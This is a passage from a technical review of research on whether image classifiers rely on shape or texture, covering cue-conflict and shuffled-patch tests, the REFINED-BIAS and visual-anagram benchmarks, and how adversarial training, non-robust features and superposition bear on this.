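Familiarity may explain part of these gains. Many modern recipes include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, exposing the network to abrupt borders and displaced parts. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues list, eight of the networks were trained with CutMix and four without. Those trained with it kept 44% to 76% of their accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle, while the others kept 22% to 42%. The recipes also differ in other ways, but Burgert and colleagues warn that such similarities between training and test may affect the results.

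The results also show a difference between people and networks that fits the older account. People lost slightly more from the 3-by-3 shuffle than from the texture filter, while 11 of the 12 networks in the study, including CLIP, lost more from the texture filter. None of the 12 networks was adversarially trained.

### Does shuffling remove only shape?

Shuffling breaks every pattern that crosses the border between two patches, whether it belongs to a part or a surface. In a 6-by-6 grid, fewer than 30% of all the 20-by-20-pixel squares in a picture lie wholly inside one patch, compared with about two thirds in a 3-by-3 grid. For 33-pixel squares, the largest that a BagNet can process, the shares are about 3% and 44%. The rows of keys on a keyboard count as texture under Burgert and colleagues' definition because they form a repeated pattern, but if the keys are 20 pixels wide, the 6-by-6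 shuffle disrupts most of that pattern. The standard ResNet-50's drop from 83% to 28% therefore cannot be attributed to shape alone.

Burgert and colleagues report that shuffling leaves texture untouched, with a score of 1.000 out of 1. But their score measures only variation within 11-pixel windows and the share of fine detail in the picture, and it is capped at 1, so it can't rise when shuffling adds edges. The added edges themselves lower accuracy. When the researchers drew the borders of an 8-by-8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures, leaving every part of the object in place, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy. The lines interrupt some contours, and displacing the patches clearly does further damage, since the model kept only 7% after real shuffling.

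The alterations may also differ in strength. The bilateral filter leaves about half of the measured texture (0.52), whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the measured shape (0.18). If one alteration removes more of what identifies the object, it will reduce accuracy more, even in a network that relies on both cues equally.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They point out that the two scores have no common scale, since moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape score without making the object any harder to recognise. Their alternative describes every picture by a fixed set of measurements of its colour and detail, made without a neural network, and calculates how well these separate the 16 categories:

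J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with a Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by smoothly warping the picture, which avoids the artificial borders. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks in the comparison lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests they rely more on texture than shape.

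This reverses the ranking, but the correction has weaknesses too. Blur softens outlines as well as surfaces, and it lowered one of the two shape scores to 0.57. The damage measure depends partly on where in the picture each detail lies, so it may count as damage some movement that a network tolerates. That would make warping look milder than it should at a given level of damage. Jiang and colleagues accept that their result holds only for these alterations, networks and measurements. They tested no adversarially trained networks either. Together, the two studies show that the ranking of shape and texture depends on how researchers remove each cue.

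### Easy pictures and the meaning of "local shape"

For their main experiment, Burgert and colleagues chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added some by hand for three categories. Such photographs probably offer several good cues at once, so removing one reduces accuracy only a little. In a further analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative accuracy averaged 62% with weakened texture and 24% with disrupted local shape, against 80% and 28% in the main experiment. The choice of photographs may not explain the whole difference, because the classes in the further analysis are also narrower, and telling similar dog breeds apart may require more surface detail. Either way, the main experiment makes networks look less dependent on texture than they are on the full task. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes, so the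 ranking is not a product of the main experiment's design.

The dispute is partly about what "texture" means. In the cue-conflict test, it covers any local pattern that survives when style transfer discards its position, which can include a wheel or the neck of a bottle. Burgert and colleagues call these local shape and reserve "texture" for repeated patterns and fine surface detail. They suggest that the original experiment may have detected reliance on local shape. On this reading, both studies describe a network that recognises objects mostly from medium-sized pieces. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the 3-by-3 shuffle broke up the outline, which agrees with the BagNet results. How much the finest detail matters is still disputed, but a loss of 20% to 38% after a filter removes only half of it is not negligible.

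### Cleaner cues

Kim and colleagues instead rebuilt the cues in a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that they recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 pictures in each. For the shape categories, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture categories, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them.

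People agree much more about the REFINED-BIAS pictures than about the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture in REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 in the cue-conflict images. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the REFINED-BIAS categories were chosen to be distinctive, and people had to name two things in each cue-conflict image but only one in each REFINED-BIAS picture. Still, 0.29 is low for a cue that is supposed to identify a category.

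The scoring also differs. For each picture, a network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. The network's shape sensitivity, S, is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity, T, is its average on the texture pictures. Shape preference is S / (S + T). A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, almost an even balance, but its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 22%.

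These two results are compatible. No picture in REFINED-BIAS contains two competing cues, and no category appears in both halves, so the "preference" compares how well a network recognises some objects, such as hourglasses, by their contours with how well it recognises others, such as strawberries, by their surfaces. As with shape bias, the two sensitivities are more informative than their ratio.

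Kim and colleagues tested adversarial training using 12 robust ResNet-50s with different perturbation budgets. On the cue-conflict images, shape bias rose from 22% for the standard network to 74% for the one with the largest ℓ2 budget. On REFINED-BIAS, the preference of the 12 networks did not differ significantly from that of the standard network (p = 0.49). All 12 had lower texture sensitivity than the standard network, and only three had higher shape sensitivity. The network with the 74% shape bias was worse than the standard network with both cues, scoring 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized and ordinary images together scored 0.73 for shape.

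Kim and colleagues assumed that adversarial training would not affect the preference, so they treat the unchanged preference as a sign that their benchmark works. That reasoning is circular if the question is what adversarial training does. The result also depends on the categories, because the robust networks did differ significantly from the standard network (p = 0.006) when Kim and colleagues repeated the test with less distinctive ones. The sensitivities are better evidence than the significance test. However, white contours on black are unlike anything in the training data, and a robust network might handle outlines in photographs better.

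### The same pieces in a different order

A network might recognise contours without recognising how parts fit together. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) had already questioned whether a network that ignores a texture taken from another image must be using the overall arrangement of an object. Doshi and colleagues built a test for this from visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator produces both pictures at once by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step in a way that suits both arrangements.

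The two pictures share all their pieces, so a network cannot tell the wolf from the elephant by the pieces alone. A network's configural shape score is the share of the 72 pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Guessing among the nine animals would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs. Unlike shape bias, this score cannot rise just because a network becomes less sensitive to texture.

A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on labelled pictures scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained on captioned pictures, scored 77.8%. The two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet. The best networks did nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the new patterns that form where pieces meet are evidently not enough to solve the task.

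Across the 86 networks, the configural score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. It correlated with robustness to noise at 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias, and with a tendency to classify by the object rather than the background at 0.76, against 0.32. The test covers a narrow range of objects, since its pictures are all computer-generated paintings of animals, but these correlations suggest that it measures something more widely useful.

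Doshi and colleagues found that the shape bias of adversarially trained convolutional networks on cue-conflict images rose with the perturbation budget, but their configural scores did not. Training on stylized images also had little or no effect on the configural score. Each pair counts for 1.4 percentage points, so the test could have missed a very small improvement, but it showed none comparable to the rise in shape bias. A robust network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as a cat may therefore have become less responsive to the skin without getting better at recognising how the parts of a cat are arranged.

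## Training on images whose labels look wrong to people

A robust network may choose shape more often simply because it has stopped using other features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the correct label but that people cannot see. In their account, standard networks learn these patterns, small perturbations can change them, and adversarial training forces a network to do without them. Their best evidence is a network that was trained only on pictures with wrong-looking labels, such as cats labelled "deer", and still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

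### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Their definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A useful feature is also robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation that the budget allows:

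E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose dogs are labeled +1 and cats −1, and a feature equals +1 for 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, and −1 for the rest. Its correlation with the label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a perturbation within the budget can move the feature by at most 0.1, the correlation stays at 0.5 or above, and the feature is robust. If a perturbation can move it by 0.9, the correlation falls to −0.3, so the feature points to the wrong class on average. Such a feature is useful but non-robust, and standard training does not penalize a classifier for using it.

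### A training set built from a robust network

If non-robust features make standard networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set using a robust ResNet-50.

For each training image x, say a cat, they recorded g(x), the activations in the network's last layer before the class scores. They then took another training image at random, regardless of its class, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to bring its activations close to those of the cat:

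minimize ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over x_r

The finished image x_r kept the label "cat". The features that the robust network uses have nearly the same values in x_r as in the cat photograph. Its other features should come from the random starting image, so they should not predict the label. This assumes that the optimization does not change them, which nobody can check directly.

For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues used the same procedure on a standard network to build a "non-robust dataset". Each image tends to look like the one it started from, so many of the labels seem wrong. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm.

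| Training | Unaltered images | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. This is still far below the result of adversarial training, so a network trained on the robust dataset gains only part of the original network's robustness. Some of the shortfall arises because the rebuilt images differ from ordinary ones. When the test images were rebuilt in the same way, accuracy under the same attack rose to 62.49%. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images,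 so the images probably do not just encode the old network's weights.

### Cats labelled "deer"

The non-robust dataset suggests that networks can learn from patterns people do not recognise. But its construction did not limit how much the pixels could change, so the images might contain some visible traces of the labelled class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a stricter experiment that allowed only small perturbations.

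In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and chose a wrong target class for each image. They used a 100-step attack to perturb each image until the network assigned it to the target class, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, this budget would change each pixel value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then replaced each original label with the target class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

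In one version of the dataset, the target class was random (and so occasionally the correct one). In the other, it was the next class on the list, so cats were labelled "deer" and deer were labelled "dog". The researchers trained new networks on these images in the standard way and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with shifted labels, where guessing would give 10%. They repeated the procedure on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Accuracy there was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the original images.

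The shifted labels are stronger evidence that the perturbations contain patterns also found in ordinary photographs. Two rules fit that training set: "if it looks like a cat, answer deer" and "if it contains the pattern that the attack adds for deer, answer deer". A network that had learned the first kind of rule would answer "dog" for an ordinary photograph of a deer, because the deer in its training set had that label. The second rule gives the right answer only if ordinary photographs of deer also contain the pattern, since the test images are unperturbed. If the perturbations exploited only a quirk of the first network, their patterns would not occur in ordinary photographs, and the new network could not have reached 43.7% accuracy on the test images.

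Ilyas and colleagues also tested the network on photographs whose labels they had shifted in the same way, so that a network relying on the visible objects would score well. Accuracy was only 16.2%, so the network had relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible objects, even though both predicted its training labels. When they used a robust network to make the perturbations, the result reversed. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. A small perturbation rarely changes a robust network's output, so the attack had added little that predicted the new label, and the new network relied mainly on the visible objects.

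The theory may also explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. Networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes these features will mislead all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. Adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

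### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described a simple model in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η × y and variance 1, where η is small.

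With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 × y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy should therefore rely on the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, twice η, can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y. The average of the weak features then gives the right label only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

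Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at most D, its accuracy under this attack is at most 19 × D. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. This is because the attack makes an input whose strong feature is right look exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of unaltered inputs, so a classifier that gets 99% of unaltered inputs right can misclassify at most a fifth of that 5%. It must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases, and under attack the same choice is a mistake.

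Adversarial training discards the weak features in this model because they don't meet the definition of a robust feature. Under attack, the strong feature's correlation with the label drops from 0.90 to 0.84, while each weak feature's drops from 0.03 to −0.03. Any weight on a weak feature therefore increases the loss on attacked inputs. For a standard kind of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

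More data would not help, because the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy comes from the data distribution itself. Results on real data were roughly similar. Adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, but it reduced accuracy on the full training sets. On handwritten digits, a standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while a robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. The theoretical model assumes that no robust feature is fully reliable. That may not hold for photographs of animals, which people classify well without using imperceptible patterns, so the model shows that a conflict can occur but does not show that it is unavoidable in vision.

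### Bugs or features?

The title of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues can be read as saying that all adversarial examples come from useful features. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Goh and Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the experiments with wrong-looking labels. The dispute has since been about what the results mean.

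Visible cues account for part of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels. A perturbation toward "deer" may slightly strengthen visible, robust signs of a deer, and when labels are random, even a slight trace predicts them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images using only provably robust features. After training with random labels, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. After training with shifted labels, it reached only 6.81%, below chance, as one would expect if the robust features pointed to the wrong class. Visible cues therefore don't explain the success with shifted labels.

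*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled and trained a new network on them with those wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of this.

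Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted much of this description but thought it supported their view. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, the next network learns a real association between green and frogs from that error. The first network must have learned useful features before it can pass them on. Wallace's comparison also obscures a difference in how the labels were chosen. His wrong labels depended on the visible content of each picture, but a shifted label depends only on the original class, so the useful information about deer in a cat picture labelled "deer" has to come from the perturbation.

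In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised the objection that most changed the claim. He made adversarial examples that fool one network but carry no useful feature. An ordinary attack changes the image in whatever direction raises the network's score for the target class, and that direction may include real signs of the class. Nakkiran also required that ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, still classify the altered image correctly. In the ℓ2 norm, both attacks fooled the original network more than 99% of the time. The ordinary examples also made a newly trained network choose the target class 82.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for Nakkiran's.

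He repeated the experiment with shifted labels. Training on the ordinary adversarial examples gave 33.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, but training on his gave 2.8%. The network trained on his examples had instead learned to give the object visible in each image its shifted label, and it scored 70.8% on test images with shifted labels. So adversarial examples can exploit a fault in one particular network.

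Nakkiran also built a task in which the data seem to contain no fragile features. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorized the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early made the network robust, so the weakness came from overfitting.

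Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to exclude such faults. They claimed only that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing every fault would still leave some vulnerability. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks and that a network trained on them learns nothing useful, which fits the proposed link between transfer and useful features. Their reply holds up, but they concede that the experiments do not measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from each source. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still distinguishes adversarial examples that use useful non-robust features from those that do not, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

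Networks do not always rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible objects. When Nakkiran used ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, which changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the new network scored 23.7% on correct labels and 40.4% on shifted ones. The perturbations still carried useful information, but the objects had more influence. Which of the two has more influence seems to depend on the attack and the details of training.

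The formal definition is also too broad. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) points out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the predictive pattern in the data is robust. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but noted that their experiment rules out this explanation, because if the features were such mixtures, the attack would alter only the useless part, and a network trained on the resulting images would learn nothing about the target class. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definition expresses, and Goh considered finding a better definition an open problem.

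### Do these features help with other tasks?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a real feature should be useful to networks that learn in other ways, not only to those trained to predict labels. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 by activation matching, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on the rebuilt images with four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, networks learned without labels by matching altered versions of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches or removing noise. The researchers then attached a simple classifier to each network to measure how much the network's features revealed about the categories.

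Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved on the original images. This ratio was at least 0.791 for the robust dataset with every method, but fell to 0.307 for the non-robust dataset with the worst method. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

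These results narrow the theory but do not refute its central claim, which was only about predicting labels. The test may also favour robust features, because both datasets came from networks trained with labels, and faint patterns that merely separate ten categories are of little use to a method that fills in missing patches. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by extracting non-robust features from networks trained without labels, but these did not carry over to other methods either. The robust features did, which suggests that they describe the image more fully.

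The robust dataset did worse when Li and colleagues tested networks trained on it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4 on the scale of 0 to 255, accuracy was 3.52% after training with labels and 0.23% after contrastive learning. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained with labels still got 18.93%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had found with the same budget. Removing non-robust features from the images therefore gives some protection against the type of attack considered when the dataset was built, but it can't replace adversarial training.

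### Superposition

The theory of Ilyas and colleagues places the weakness mostly in the data. A newer account places it in how a network stores its features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each one a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement is known as superposition. It works well as long as few features are active at once, but each active feature adds a little to the apparent strength of the others:

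reading of feature j = a_j + Σ a_i × (v_i · v_j), summed over all i other than j

Here a_i is the strength of feature i, and v_i · v_j is the overlap between the directions of features i and j, each of length 1. Suppose 200 features each overlap with the "deer" feature by 0.1, and an attack raises each of them by 0.05. This raises the reading for "deer" by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, even though the attack adds no deer to the image and changes no single feature much. The perturbation would look like noise to a person, because the features it raises need not have anything in common except their overlap with "deer".

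Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ImageNet, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of features, on ResNet-18s with different degrees of robustness. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. This evidence is indirect because they could not vary superposition directly in the ResNets, so it does not show that superposition causes the ResNets' vulnerability.

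In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled how small artificial networks arranged their features. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and they transferred better between networks that had arranged their features alike. The transfer rate was 5% when the training data left the arrangement free, and 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

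The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, but at 0.16 when it had ten. A strong penalty on large weights, which makes a network use fewer dimensions, raised the correlation to 0.79 in networks whose last layer was not narrowed. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples, but Stevinson and colleagues do not regard it as necessary, and they present their account as a complement to the theory of non-robust features.

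Superposition could also explain the cats labelled "deer". Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful in ordinary images, so a new network can learn useful features from them. They did not test this on the relabelled images. If they are right, a feature might be fragile in one network and robust in another, and adversarial training might partly separate features the network already had, as well as discard some.

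### Robust features and the features people use

Tsipras and colleagues expected robust networks to be closer to human vision, and the theory of Ilyas and colleagues makes this prediction more specific. A robust network should lose the features that a perturbation within its budget can reverse. People cannot see many of these features, so a larger share of the remaining ones should be visible. The rebuilt datasets fit this prediction. Matching a robust network's activations can produce images that people recognise, whereas matching a standard network's mostly does not. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the distinction between robust and non-robust features to medical images, and also describes non-robust features as noise-like patterns that people generally cannot interpret.

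But visible features need not be the ones people use. A blue sky behind an airplane correlates with the label, and a small perturbation can't change its color much, so it can be a robust feature even though it is spurious. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training moves all the weight to the strong feature, whatever it represents, so the robust classifier would depend entirely on the background if that were the strong feature. Some experiments find that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds.

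The choice of norm also matters. For a simple case with two normally distributed classes, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm mixes the distances that matter for the data with ordinary pixel distance, and that a larger budget gives pixel distance more influence. People judge similarity differently. Moving a photograph a few pixels sideways can produce a large ℓ2 change that hardly anyone notices, while a faint but visible marking on an animal's coat may fall within the budget. Adversarial training can therefore stop a network from using some details that people rely on, while leaving it sensitive to changes that people ignore.

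The theory also does not predict a preference for shape over texture, because people can see elephant skin as easily as the outline of a cat, and both can survive the perturbation.

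## Robust networks on cue-conflict and altered images

Researchers have directly tested whether robust networks rely more on shape than on texture, using the cue-conflict images and ordinary photographs altered to weaken one cue at a time. On the cue-conflict images, adversarial training makes networks rely much more on shape. Results on the altered photographs are more mixed.

### Saliency maps and altered photographs

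Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small pictures) and Caltech-256 (about 30,600 photographs in 257 categories). For each dataset, they trained nine robust networks with different attacks and budgets. The Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256 networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet with standard training.

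Zhang and Zhu first compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's answer. The simplest map is the gradient of the log probability of a class with respect to every pixel value. Such gradients are noisy, so they averaged them over 100 copies of the picture, each with different random noise added. The maps of standard networks remained speckled, while those of robust networks were sparse and mostly traced the contours of the object. A large gradient along a contour shows that small changes there would change the log probability, but not that the network recognises the contour as a whole. Wichmann and Geirhos judge that saliency methods in general do not yet explain what a network has learned.

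The altered photographs are better evidence. Zhang and Zhu redrew some in the style of random paintings, as in Stylized-ImageNet, and cut others into grids and shuffled the patches. They also saturated photographs, which pushes every pixel value v (from 0 to 1) toward one end of the scale:

v_new = ½ + ½ × sign(2v − 1) × |2v − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. At p = 1,024 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.998 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.002, which removes most gentle shading but keeps the borders between light and dark areas.

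Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, so as a control Zhang and Zhu undertrained a standard network to give it similarly low accuracy. The table gives results on Caltech-256 for that network, a fully trained standard network and a robust network with an ℓ2 budget of 8. Each score on altered photographs includes only those that the network classified correctly before they were altered.

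| Caltech-256 photographs | Standard | Undertrained | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Redrawn as paintings | 16.8% | 9.8% | 21.6% |
| Saturated (p = 1,024) | 20.0% | 23.1% | 49.3% |
| Shuffled, 2-by-2 grid | 84.8% | 75.6% | 63.4% |
| Shuffled, 4-by-4 grid | 51.5% | 33.4% | 22.2% |
| Shuffled, 8-by-8 grid | 10.8% | 6.0% | 8.5% |

Low accuracy cannot explain the gains on painted and saturated photographs, because the undertrained network shows little or no gain on either. But it explains much of the loss from shuffling on Caltech-256. With a 4-by-4 grid, the robust network scored 29 points below the standard one, and the undertrained network scored 18 points below. Low accuracy explains less of the loss on Tiny ImageNet, where the standard network scored 24.9% with the same grid, the undertrained one 23.6% and a robust network of similar accuracy 18.2%. Robust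 networks therefore depend more on patterns that shuffling breaks, but the difference is smaller than the raw comparison on Caltech-256 suggests.

### The shift on conflict images

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used the cue-conflict test to compare standard and adversarially trained versions of three ImageNet networks, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 for the adversarial training. Shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers matching either the shape or the texture, rose from 22.2% to 70.4% for ResNet-50, from 26.4% to 65.3% for AlexNet and from 25.1% to 65.6% for GoogLeNet. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell steeply, e.g. from 76.1% to 57.9% for ResNet-50.

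In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five ResNet-50s from one public collection, trained with ℓ2 perturbation budgets of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Shape bias rose with each increase in the budget. The most robust network had a stronger shape bias than nearly all of the 52 networks in the study, but a weaker one than people.

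The shift toward shape also occurs with the ℓ∞ norm and in vision transformers. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested three sizes of ResNet trained with both norms, along with a family of vision transformers called XCiT. To compare the norms, they paired budgets that left networks with about the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, such as an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4 on the scale of 0 to 255. People gave the shape category for 78% of the conflict images, and a standard ResNet-50 did so for 17%. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's figure to 44% with the ℓ2 budget and 43% with the ℓ∞ budget. The smallest transformer went from 26% to 47% under ℓ∞ training.

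The 44% here and the 70% from Chen and colleagues reflect much the same behaviour, calculated differently. Gavrikov and colleagues divided the number of shape answers by all 1,280 images, including the 80 whose shape and texture categories match. Chen and colleagues left out those 80 and divided the number of shape answers by the number of answers that matched either cue. Their six networks matched a cue on between 669 and 877 of the remaining 1,200 images, so a shape bias of 70.4% means the robust ResNet-50 answered by shape on between 39% and 51% of the 1,200.

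How close robust networks seem to people depends on the choice of denominator. Adversarial training closed about 65% of the gap in shape bias between ResNet-50 and human observers, who scored 95.9%, but only about 44% of the gap in the share of all images answered by shape. The second measure is more informative because a network cannot improve on it just by giving fewer texture answers. Even so, the share of shape answers more than doubled, a larger change than most of the training methods that Hermann and colleagues tried produced.

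Doshi and colleagues found again in 2025 that shape bias rises with the budget. These results are not all independent, because Gavrikov and colleagues took their ResNets from the same public collection as the 2021 study, and most of the experiments use the same 1,280 images. In some of those images, Kim and colleagues could trace the contours of the object meant to supply only texture. The shift toward shape is well established, but its size depends partly on these images.

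### Recognising objects with one cue missing

A network that prefers shape when shape and texture conflict may still be poor at recognising shape alone. Chen and colleagues therefore altered ordinary ImageNet photographs. They shuffled patches to break up shape, and they removed texture by redrawing photographs as paintings, reducing them to pure black and white, or replacing the object with its silhouette. The table also includes the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, such as noise and blur. Each cell shows the standard network's accuracy before the arrow and the robust network's after it.

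| Altered photographs | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Redrawn as paintings | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 35.1% → 44.9% | 58.3% → 38.8% | 56.9% → 48.8% |

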